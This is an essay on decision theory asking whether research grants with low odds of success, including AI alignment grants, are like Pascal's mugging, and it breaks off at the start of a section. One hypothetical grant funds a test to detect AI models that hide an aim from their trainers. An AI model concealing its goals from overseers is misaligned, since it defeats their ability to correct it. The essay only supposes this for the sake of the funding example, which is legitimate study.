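# How ordinary long-shot bets differ from Pascal's mugging

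## The mugging and the long-shot research grant

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger promises an enormous reward, or threatens an enormous harm, and asks for a small payment. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the possible gain or loss is so large that even a tiny chance of honesty seems to justify paying. Most people think paying would be a mistake, but philosophers disagree about why.

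Some ordinary decisions resemble the mugging. A foundation that funds early-stage research may expect most of its projects to fail but hope that one success will be worth more than all the failures cost. This is a long-shot bet, which will probably fail but may be worth making because success would be so valuable. Critics sometimes call such bets "Pascalian", especially when discussing work on the risks of artificial intelligence. They mean that the bets share whatever makes paying the mugger seem wrong. Defenders reply that a one-in-twenty chance of success has little in common with a mugger's promise.

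### Expected value and Pascal's wager

The arguments for both kinds of bet use expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson give an example in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Someone offers to toss a fair coin and pay you $10 if it lands heads, while you pay $1 if it lands tails. The expected value of taking the bet is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, meaning you would gain an average of $4.50 per toss over a long run of tosses. The expected value of declining is 0, so you should take the bet if money is all you care about and each dollar matters to you as much as the last.

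When options are ranked by expected value, a proportionally larger prize makes up for a lower chance of winning it. If the chance halves and the prize's value doubles, the expected value stays the same. The rule has no cutoff, so this still holds when the chance is tiny and the prize immense.

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal applied the trade between probability and payoff to an infinite payoff in his argument for religious commitment. He reasoned that salvation would be infinitely good, and that infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. A person who gives God's existence any chance should therefore wager for God, since every alternative has only a finite expected value.

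Many of the standard objections to the wager are objections to its infinite prize. Orthodox decision theory excludes infinite values. It requires that if you prefer salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, some gamble between salvation and nothing must be exactly as good to you as the dollar. If salvation has infinite value, no such gamble exists, because even the smallest chance of it is better than the dollar and a zero chance is worse. Another objection is that the calculation doesn't single out wagering for God as the best choice. As Hájek and Jackson explain, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager also has infinite expected value, and so does leaving the decision to a lottery with a million tickets.

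A large finite prize causes neither problem. Half the chance of winning it is worth half as much, and the usual axioms apply. The mugging uses only finite values, so it remains a puzzle even for someone who has dismissed the wager as a misuse of infinity.

### Yudkowsky's threat

The name comes from *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, three to the power of three and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 layers, and the stranger's number has one more arrow than that.

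Yudkowsky was troubled that such a large number can be written in so few symbols. Formal versions of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, base a hypothesis's starting probability on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each additional bit halves that probability. Adding another arrow to the number lengthens the program only slightly but enormously increases the number of victims. The stranger's story is complicated, so its probability is extremely small, but not nearly small enough to offset 3↑↑↑↑3 victims.

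One common reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, with opposite demands, whose infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky thought this reply much harder to rely on in the finite case, because the probabilities would have to balance exactly. Even the slightest difference between them, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would settle the decision. A person would dismiss the mugger's threat, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI following the formal rule would have no instinct to do so, and that the threat could override everything else in its calculations. He offered no solution, and wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

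### Bostrom's dialogue

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into an offer and worked through the arithmetic. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Pascal in a dark alley and proposes a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring double its value to Pascal's house tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the offer rises to ten times the value.

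The mugger then asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal says perhaps one in 1,000. The mugger replies that in that case he will bring back 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, so he is promising 20,000, and a one-in-1,000 chance of that is worth 20. Pascal answers that one in 1,000 was his estimate for a promise of 100 livres. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to return with 20,000, and doubts that he even has that much money.

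The mugger changes his approach. He has heard that Pascal maximises expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for Pascal, and that he measures it in happy days of life. Pascal confirms this. Two thousand happy days are twice as good to him as one thousand, with no upper limit. He is not averse to risk, and he values later days as much as earlier ones. The mugger then says he has magical powers from the Seventh Dimension and can give Pascal any finite amount of utility.

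Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers at one in a quadrillion (1 in 10<sup>15</sup>). The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (1 in 10<sup>16</sup>). The mugger names a reward only after hearing this answer. The order matters because Pascal has already committed himself to a probability that does not fall as the promise grows.

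The rest is multiplication. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger calls this 1 unit. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be worth exactly 1 unit in expectation, so the trade would be fair and Pascal would gain nothing by it. The mugger says he is feeling generous and offers 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10<sup>18</sup>:

(1 ÷ 10<sup>16</sup>) × 10<sup>18</sup> − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99

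Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected gain of nearly 100. He admits that he can find no flaw in the mathematics. He tries one last time to escape by mentioning his doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Being more sceptical would not have protected Pascal. If he had said one in a quintillion (1 in 10<sup>18</sup>), the mugger could have offered 100 quintillion days and the expected gain would have been the same. As long as Pascal's probability is above zero and stays fixed as the promise grows, a large enough promise will make the expected gain exceed the loss.

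Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal doesn't need to meet a mugger, because any passer-by might, with some minuscule probability, have the same powers and generosity. He should therefore press his wallet on strangers. But some of them might equally punish him for it with many days of misery, and once he takes all such possibilities seriously, it becomes hard to say how the sums will turn out. The mugging seems to show that maximizing expected value can require something foolish, while these further possibilities suggest a different problem, that the method may give no usable answer when probabilities are this small.

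### Fanaticism

The mugger appeals to a principle that philosophers call fanaticism, the view that any sure modest good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* states it with two lotteries, a safe one that gives a value *v* for certain and a risky one that gives a value *V* with probability ε and otherwise nothing. According to fanaticism, for every finite *v* and every ε above zero, however small, there is some finite *V* that makes the risky lottery better.

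The claim is that, once someone has fixed the probability, there is a prize large enough to make the risky option better. The prize needed can differ from one probability to another. The claim follows for anyone who maximises expected value and thinks there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be, since any *V* greater than *v* ÷ ε is large enough. Suppose the safe option saves 1,000 people from malaria and the risky one has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. The risky option has the higher expected value if success would save more than 10 million people. If success would save a billion, the expected value is 100,000 lives.

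Wilkinson's leading example is a choice about research funding. A donor has $2,000. One charity will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies whether positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the very distant future, could run computations, because there is a remote chance that minds might then live blissful lives forever. Even if the donation had only one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of making the difference, the positronium research would have the higher expected value. The example involves infinitely many lives, but a sufficiently large finite number would give the same ranking.

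Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson shares the intuition but defends fanaticism because he thinks the ways of avoiding it are worse. Other work supports him at least in finding serious problems with the alternatives. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, requiring us to give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of enormous gain. It may be timid, requiring us to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Or it may be non-transitive, allowing A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) takes the middle position that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out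 only the most thorough versions of fanaticism and its opposite.

These results imply that rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks, even if it would be a convenient way to refuse the mugger without giving up other long shots. They leave open the narrower question of whether a research grant needs anything like fanaticism to justify it.

### Hits-based giving

Some funders say openly that they expect to fail most of the time. Holden Karnofsky explained the reasoning in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. He wrote that the organisation was willing to support work that was "more than 90% likely to fail", provided the expected value was high enough. He compared two grants of $1 million. The first would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The second would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing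 5,000. Karnofsky regarded them as equally promising, since each prevents 500 deaths in expectation.

He called the approach "hits-based giving", by analogy with venture capital, where a few very successful investments make up for many that fail. He supported it with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crop yields that many people now regard as the start of the Green Revolution, which may have saved a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a private philanthropist, was by one account the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. A portfolio with one such success and many failures would still have done very well per dollar. He also argued that philanthropists are well placed to take such risks, because they don't have to make a profit or justify each decision to a wide public.

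The history shows that long shots sometimes succeed, but not how often. Karnofsky acknowledged the problem of survivorship bias, where people remember the successes and never hear of the projects that failed, but he thought his examples came from a fairly small field of candidates.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and kept the policy. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* repeats the example of the two $1 million grants and covers a longer record. In 2017 the organisation began to fund David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which was trying to bring unproven machine-learning methods into protein design. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Hits-Based Giving* also lists disappointments. The organisation's funding has advanced the science of gene drives, a genetic technique for controlling malaria, but this work has not yet saved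 lives. After COVID-19 the organisation supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but governments never authorised most of the proposed spending.

In its current statement, Coefficient Giving also says that it cannot calculate expected value precisely, and suspects that its models and intuitions err more often towards optimism than towards pessimism. For these reasons, and because failed bets have real costs, it treats uncertainty as a possible reason to choose a safer grant even when the expected value of a riskier one "looks high in theory". It does not fund a project if it cannot tell what success would look like, and its staff forecast the odds of success and check those forecasts later. Bostrom's Pascal, by contrast, pays once he calculates that the expected value exceeds the price. Coefficient Giving's caution is a matter of judgement, though, with no rule for how far to mark down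 an estimate or when to disregard one.

### A grant with a 5% chance of success

Suppose a funder has $1 million for one two-year project in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Real grants come in this size. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) offers up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, for projects of one to three years. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy said it planned to spend about $40 million over five months, on anything from credits for using AI models to seed money for new organisations.

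The researchers in the example want to build a test that detects whether an AI model is hiding an aim from the people who trained it. An outside group will prepare a set of models, some with a hidden aim and some without, and the project succeeds if the test reliably distinguishes them. The funder's staff read the proposal, talk to specialists and estimate a 5% chance of success. We assume that in the other 95% of cases the money buys nothing useful.

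Whether the grant is worth making then depends on how valuable a working test would be. Suppose the funder could instead spend the $1 million on Karnofsky's safe grant, which would certainly prevent 500 deaths. The project matches that if success is as valuable as preventing 10,000 deaths, because 5% of 10,000 is 500. If the staff judge success to be as valuable as preventing 20,000 deaths, the expected value is equivalent to preventing 1,000 deaths, and the project looks twice as good as the safe grant.

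The 20,000 is harder to defend than the 5%. It depends on how likely an AI-caused catastrophe is, for which published estimates exist, and on how much one good test would reduce that likelihood. The 5% is only the chance that the test works. The chance that the grant prevents a catastrophe must be smaller, because a working test could be unnecessary or developers could ignore it.

On paper, though, the funder is doing what Pascal did. Pascal gives up one happy day for a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and calculates an expected gain of 99 days. The funder gives up preventing 500 deaths for a one-in-twenty chance of preventing the equivalent of 20,000, and calculates an expected gain of 500 prevented deaths. Both will probably achieve nothing, and both justify the choice by multiplying the payoff by its probability.

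## How small the odds are, and why size alone draws no line

The most obvious difference between the funder and Pascal is that the funder is 500 trillion times more likely to get something in return. The funder's odds seem good enough to clear the funder of the charge of falling for a mugging. It is much harder to say how small the odds would have to be for that charge to be fair, and some bets with tiny odds look perfectly sensible.

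### The break-even multiple

A bet breaks even when its expected value equals its cost. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the payoff has to be 1 ÷ *p* times the cost, so 1 ÷ *p* is the bet's break-even multiple. The multiple is 10 for research with a 10% chance of success, 100 for research with a 1% chance, and 10<sup>16</sup> for the mugger's offer in Bostrom's dialogue.

Returns of 10 to 100 times the cost are unusual, but research has sometimes produced them. A funder can therefore compare a new proposal with past successes, while Pascal has no precedent for the mugger's offer. The 10 quadrillion happy days he needs to break even come to about 27 trillion years, roughly 2,000 times the age of the universe.

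The size of the odds also affects how likely a persistent gambler is to win at least once. A funder who makes 50 grants, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has about a 92% chance of at least one success. Someone who paid a different mugger every second for a century would have about a one-in-three-million chance of ever being rewarded, even if each mugger's honesty were independent.

This matters because a common defence of maximising expected value is that it works well in the long run. If you face the same choice enough times, your average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Wilkinson discusses the philosopher Bradley Monton's objection that people live only once and don't have time for very unlikely bets to succeed. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people choose for themselves, but thinks it has less in moral choices, because how well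 the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, and if all of them took very unlikely bets, some bets would eventually succeed. A research funder hardly needs this reply, since 50 grants may be enough to produce a success. The 92% does depend on the projects being independent, though, and they could all fail together if they shared a mistaken assumption.

### One in a million

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis, who works on risks to humanity's survival, argues that odds of one in a million or better should not prompt worries about Pascal's mugging. He was answering people who feared they were falling for Pascal's wager because they put the risk they worked on at only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Lewis replies that if a risk is a thousand times smaller, reducing it is a thousand times less valuable, other things being equal. That may be a good reason to work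 on something else, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the work without calculating its value.

His main evidence is that people routinely guard against risks this small and regard it as ordinary prudence. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and he puts the chance of a failure on a typical flight between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Airliners have more than one engine for this reason, pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan what to do if an engine fails during take-off. Engine failure leads to a fatal crash on at most about one in a million flights. A pilot's planning before one flight can remove only a fraction of that risk, yet we would think badly of a pilot who skipped it.

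Voting is another example. Lewis cites an estimate that the chance of casting the deciding vote is *k* ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is likely to be. With 10 million voters, the chance is at most one in a million. The chance is smaller in a larger country, but more people would benefit from a better government, so the larger payoff can make up for the smaller chance. If it were irrational to act on odds below one in a million, nobody could justify voting in an election with more than 10 million voters by its effect on the result.

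The odds are smaller for asteroids. Lewis puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. Astronomers have searched for such asteroids for decades, and engineers have begun to test ways of deflecting them. Most people seem glad that they are doing this work.

These examples show what people do and approve of, which may not be what they ought to do. Lewis acknowledges that we may spend too much on airline safety or take too much interest in politics. He replies that an ordinary expected value calculation would then show that the benefits don't justify the money or attention, so we wouldn't need a special rule against small probabilities. This is persuasive for aviation, where the costs and accident rates are well known. Voting is weaker evidence, because many people vote out of civic duty or to show support, and would do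 so even if they never considered their chance of deciding the result.

Lewis describes his threshold as very conservative. He thinks a probability of 10<sup>-2</sup> is definitely not Pascalian and one of 10<sup>-10</sup> reasonably could be, but he leaves open where the boundary lies. He also allows that different rules may apply at 10<sup>-60</sup>.

### Slicing a risk

Lewis points out that the probability attached to a choice depends on how much we count as one choice, which is a difficulty for any threshold, including his own.

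He gives the example of someone who crosses a road without looking. About 2,000 pedestrians are injured in the United Kingdom each year, out of a population of 70 million. If each person crosses a road once a day, and not looking makes an injury 100 times more likely, the risk from one careless crossing is about 8 in a million. A person who ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 would never look. But over 60 years of daily crossings, about 22,000 in all, that person's chance of at least one injury would be about 16%.

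The same thing can happen with a research grant. Suppose a million people each give $1 to the project with a 5% chance of success. If every dollar contributes equally, each donor has about a one-in-20-million chance of making the difference, which is well below Lewis's threshold. A single funder who gave the whole $1 million would have a one-in-20 chance, even though the research and its prospects would be the same.

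Lewis therefore suggests a looser test, under which a risk escapes the objection if it reaches one in a million "on at least one reasonable way to slice it". The pedestrian and the small donors pass this test, but the threshold now depends on a judgement about which ways of grouping choices are reasonable. It makes sense to add together a billion road crossings because we know that some of them will end in an injury. This does not help in the same way with muggings, because if there are no magic powers, every mugger is lying.

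### Comparisons with ordinary behaviour

Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, uses similar comparisons to defend longtermist projects, which aim to protect or improve the far future. There are many proposals for handling tiny chances of vast payoffs, all controversial. He claims that longtermist projects "shelter within the herd" of ordinary behaviour, meaning that it is hard to find a proposal that rules them out without also ruling out things most people consider sensible.

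Kokotajlo estimates that wearing a seatbelt on a 100-mile drive has about a one-in-a-million chance of saving your life, and that a vote in a US presidential election has about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding it. He also uses nuclear power as an example, because someone might object that wearing a seatbelt and voting take too little effort to compare with devoting a career to a long shot. Existing reactors have roughly a one-in-100,000 chance of core damage per year, and engineers spend a great deal of time and money on designs that would reduce this to about one in 10 million.

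For comparison, he chose the theoretical AI safety research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he considered the most speculative of the main longtermist projects. He cites estimates from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million for the chance that one additional researcher there would prevent an existential catastrophe. These odds range from better than those of the seatbelt or the vote to somewhat worse.

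As Kokotajlo says, the argument depends on those estimates being roughly right. If the true chance were more like 10<sup>-20</sup>, he thinks it would be unwise to support the research. He also thinks it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion. In his view, a critic who believes the odds are that low disagrees with the researchers about the facts, and should call them overconfident rather than accuse them of falling for a mugging. The comparison with seatbelts covers only the size of the odds. Accident records support the seatbelt figure, but no such records exist for catastrophes caused by AI.

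### Two offers with the same odds

Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* describes two offers that suggest small odds aren't what makes paying the mugger wrong, since not every bet with equally small odds seems wrong. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will prevent the deaths of a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for your pocket change, she will hand it over if snow is falling on Los Angeles at daybreak a week from now.

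Kaczmarek would back away from the man and play the warlord's game, and he expects many people would do the same. But he stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, and both are extremely unlikely to pay off. An expected-value maximiser has to treat them alike, and so does someone who ignores all outcomes below a certain probability.

The cases do not match as closely as Kaczmarek suggests. If the man offers to save a quadrillion people and the warlord ten million, the man is offering to save 100 million times as many. The two offers can then have equal expected value only if the spell is 100 million times less likely to work than the snow is to fall. A critic could say that this difference in the odds explains why we react differently to the two offers.

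We can remove the mismatch by changing the example. Suppose the man promises to save ten million children by magic, and you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he will. The warlord will release medicine for ten million children if a fair coin lands heads 30 times in a row, which is about as likely. Each offer is now worth about a hundredth of a life in expectation, a good return on pocket change. The warlord's offer still seems worth taking and the man's still seems like a con, even though the odds and stakes are the same.

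This evidence consists of intuitions that not everyone shares. A few of the people Kaczmarek spoke to thought it reasonable to turn down both offers, although they still found it especially strange that rationality might require them to pay the mugger. He thinks the cases differ because the spell would overturn our understanding of how the world works, whereas snow in Los Angeles would not. Even if that explanation is wrong, the two cases count against any rule of ignoring all one-in-a-billion chances. They are compatible with Lewis's view, since he says only that odds above one in a million are acceptable. Odds of one in a billion are therefore not enough to show that a bet is Pascalian, though odds of one in twenty may be enough to rule it out.

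### From 10% to one in 10 quadrillion

A separate argument shows how hard it is to say when odds become too small. Suppose a research project has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and someone offers to exchange it for a project with a 9% chance of saving 10,000. The chance falls by a tenth and the payoff rises tenfold, so the expected number of lives saved rises from 100 to 900. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one, for an 8.1% chance of saving 100,000 lives, which raises the expected number to 8,100.

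After 328 such trades, the chance of success is about 1 in 10 quadrillion, the same as in Pascal's mugging. If each project is better than the one before, the last seems to be better than the first. Yet the last project will almost certainly save nobody, and most people would prefer the first project's 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, even though no single trade stands out as the one to refuse.

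Philosophers call this a continuum argument. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of one percent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> happy years that has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and dies that night.

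Wilkinson uses a similar sequence to argue for fanaticism. His argument requires transitivity, so that a chain of improvements adds up, and a principle he calls Minimal Tradeoffs. Under this principle, we can always reduce the chance of success to some fixed proportion of what it was, perhaps 99.9999%, and make up for the loss with a large enough increase in the payoff. The reduction can be extremely small and the increase extremely large, as long as there is never a point at which no increase would be enough.

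Anyone who accepts both principles must accept fanaticism. Wilkinson admits that some readers will prefer to reject Minimal Tradeoffs, and that doing so has no obvious drawback beyond being a little counterintuitive. He considers this argument his least compelling. Still, anyone who wants to separate research from mugging by the odds alone must either say where the trades should stop or explain why the whole sequence is misleading.

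### Accepting the last trade

We can respond to the sequence by accepting every trade, refusing at least one, or denying that a series of improvements has to lead to something better. These responses correspond to recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity in Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma, and recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. Francis's *Summary* of their paper illustrates timidity and recklessness with everyday examples. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark called "Killer Clive" to pay for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

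Someone who accepts every trade gives up something valuable and almost certainly gets nothing. Wilkinson thinks we should not rely too heavily on our dislike of this, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In a third, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies give a research funder good reason not to dismiss a 1% chance by instinct, but they are weaker evidence about a chance of 10<sup>-16</sup>, because someone who wrongly ignores a 1% chance may still be right to ignore one that is 100 trillion times smaller.

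Recklessness also causes trouble that doesn't depend on anyone's instincts. The best-known example is the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Suppose you have tickets for two separate gambles of this kind. Whatever prize the first one gives you will be finite, so you would gladly exchange it for the second ticket. That suggests the second ticket is better than the first, even though they are identical.

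Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a version of this problem, not only expected value theory. According to a reckless theory, for any payoff there is a larger one such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than having the first for certain, a still larger one such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than having the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that combines all these chances is better than every one of its own possible results. A reckless person must therefore abandon one of two principles that are very hard to doubt. One is that if prospect A is better than every possible result of prospect B, then A is better than B. The other is that if A is sure to turn out at least as well as B, then A is at least as good as B.

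Theorists disagree on how to handle this. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many have concluded that letting utility grow without limit is irrational. Others allow it and have devised new ways to rank such gambles, but no longer try to assign them ordinary numbers as expected values.

Reckless people also become obsessed with infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward is better than any sure thing, the same chance of an infinite reward must be at least as good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It can use its resources to build an excellent finite utopia or to search for a way to produce infinite value. If its people were reckless, they would probably use nearly all of them on the search and continue as long as they had any doubt that it would fail.

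### Refusing one of the trades

A timid person avoids all this by refusing at least one trade, no matter how much the payoff increases. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this is harder to accept than it sounds. Under a timid theory, for example, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people might be at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large.

An improved machine saves 10,000 people if the ticket wins, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. This is clearly better than the original, because it will probably save ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. The next version saves 100,000 people, or 998 if it malfunctions, which is better again. After 1,000 improvements, the machine saves 10<sup>1,003</sup> people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. This gives a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people, which under the timid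 theory is no better than where we started. To avoid the contradiction, a timid person must claim that, at some step, saving one more person in the unlikely case of a malfunction matters at least as much as saving ten times as many people in a case that is 99 times more likely.

Timidity can also make a choice depend on things that have nothing to do with it. Imagine choosing between a tiny chance of creating some happy lives and a trillion times greater chance of creating a trillion times as many. The second option seems obviously better, but on a timid theory it may not be, depending on how many happy lives there might be in a distant galaxy that we can't affect. If those lives would exist in just the cases where the second option succeeds, it adds value to an outcome that is already very good, and a timid theory may give that addition almost no weight. Wilkinson makes a similar objection,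 in which the right choice today depends on what happened in ancient Egypt. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must accept either that multiplying all the payoffs in two lotteries by the same number can change which is better, or that our rankings must be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability.

The most direct way to be timid is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below a cutoff, as Monton and others have proposed. This rule faces the slicing problem again. If the devil offers a 50% chance of ten happy years, those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cutoff. Someone who considered each way separately would ignore them all and conclude that the offer was worthless.

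Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version of the rule, which sets aside only extreme results and uses them just to break ties. With a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, we would set aside a very good result if the chance of doing at least that well was below the cutoff. This solves the slicing problem but creates an absurd contrast at the cutoff. Creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives with a chance just below it is no better than creating one life with a chance just above it. The rule doesn't get rid of long shots either. If there is no upper limit to value, a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough payoff is still better than any sure thing, and preferring that chance is hardly less objectionable than preferring a 1-in-100,000 chance.

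One argument for a cutoff is that people cannot calculate with perfect precision. We may ignore outcomes with zero probability, and a practical rule has to allow some margin of error, so perhaps we may also ignore anything below some small probability ε. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, which would let us ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything.

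The size of the odds can still matter without a cutoff. Under the theory in Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), an option is irrational only if another one stochastically dominates it, meaning the other option gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. The comparison covers the total value of the world, most of which is uncertain for reasons unrelated to the choice. Tarsney finds that the theory leaves little room for disagreement about moderate chances of modest payoffs, but much more about very small chances of very large ones. A person could often rationally refuse a bet with tiny odds. How small the odds have to be depends on what the person would give up and how uncertain the rest of the world is, so the theory sets no general threshold.

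It may not even be possible to avoid recklessness by rejecting it. Suppose you think a reckless theory of value is probably false but might be true. You treat your uncertainty about moral theories like any other uncertainty, and rank simple bets by expected utility. You also prefer one option to another whenever at least one of the theories you take seriously favours it and none of them opposes it. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show that your own utility function *u* must then be a weighted sum of the utility functions in those theories:

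*u* = α<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>*n*</sub>*u*<sub>*n*</sub>

Suppose you handle moral uncertainty by adding up the value functions of different moral theories, each with a positive weight. If one of the functions has no upper limit, the sum has none either, however small that function's weight, so your preferences will be reckless. This could equally be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently, for example by following only the theory you find most credible, which avoids the problem.

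### Giving up transitivity

The remaining option is to accept that each trade is an improvement but deny that the last project is better than the first. This fits what most people feel about the individual comparisons, but it leaves no stable ranking to act on. Someone who prefers each of the devil's tickets to the one before, but also prefers the first to the last, would pay a little for each trade and then pay again to get the original ticket back. They would end up with the same ticket and less money, and the devil could start over. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour this response, but they think it is fair to become more confident in it after reading their paper, since they have found new problems only for its rivals.

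A more radical reply is to stop asking for a consistent rule. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that when formal decision theory leads to paradox, we can do without it, as people have for almost all of history. That would excuse anyone who refuses the mugger, but it is less useful to a funder, who has to compare long shots and needs to know when the theory has stopped working.

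Tarsney (2023) concludes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism are very appealing but that we cannot satisfy them in full generality. The three responses support this conclusion, since each gives up something most people believe.

### What the trades take for granted

In the continuum argument, God and the devil truthfully tell the dying person exactly how likely each ticket is to work. Beckstead and Thomas point out that in real decisions with enormous stakes, we would wonder whether our evidence was reliable, whether someone was tricking us, or whether we were hallucinating. They suggest that reckless choices might be reasonable in the simple, clearly specified cases, and that we may resist them partly because of worries that belong to real decisions.

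As in real situations, nothing ensures that the probability falls by only a tenth when the mugger makes his promise ten times larger. Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal thinks the mugger much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. If Pascal's estimate fell to a twentieth each time the promise grew tenfold, each offer would have half the expected value of the one before. The continuum argument concerns chances that someone already knows, and gives no reason to think that an unsupported promise is as probable as the argument requires.

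It also assumes that the payoff can always grow, which soon stops being true for a real project. The funder in the earlier example has a 5% chance of preventing the equivalent of 20,000 deaths. After five trades, the funder would have about a 3% chance of preventing 2 billion deaths, and a sixth trade would take the payoff past the number of people alive. Smaller increases in the payoff would allow more trades, but even if each increase only just made up for the lost probability, the payoff would cover everyone alive by the time the odds reached about one in 8 million. For the trades to continue down to Pascal's odds, the payoff has to include something besides the survival of people now living, such as the lives of future generations or benefits produced by magic.

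Where the trades are possible, the two ends of the sequence can still differ even though there is no obvious place to stop. Removing a single grain from a heap of sand never clearly turns it into something else, but a heap is still different from a single grain. Beckstead and Thomas mention that a probability threshold could be vague in this way. This fits Lewis's position well, since he is sure about one in a hundred and unsure about one in 10 billion. But a vague threshold would still give the wrong answer about the warlord and the coin unless something besides the odds also counted.

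The case for the funder's grant does not depend on how philosophers settle this. A reckless person can accept it because its expected value is higher than the safe grant's. A timid person can accept it too, if 5% is above any cutoff they use and preventing 20,000 deaths is worth far less than the most value they think an outcome could have. Someone who rejects transitivity can compare the two grants and choose the better one.

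## Who names the stake, and when

In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger sets the size of the reward after hearing Pascal's odds. An applicant for a research grant can't do this, because the funder knew what harm it wanted to prevent, and roughly how many people that harm would affect, before the applicant wrote the proposal. This difference might explain why the mugger's offer seems worse than other bets with the same odds. If so, it would also help to defend research with much less than a 5% chance of success.

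### How Pascal loses

Pascal is right to refuse the offer of 20,000 livres for the 10 in his wallet as long as he thinks the chance of being paid is below one in 2,000, which is half the chance he gives to a promise of 100 livres. His mistake is to give a single probability when Bostrom's mugger asks about "any promise", and then to apply it to whatever reward the mugger names.

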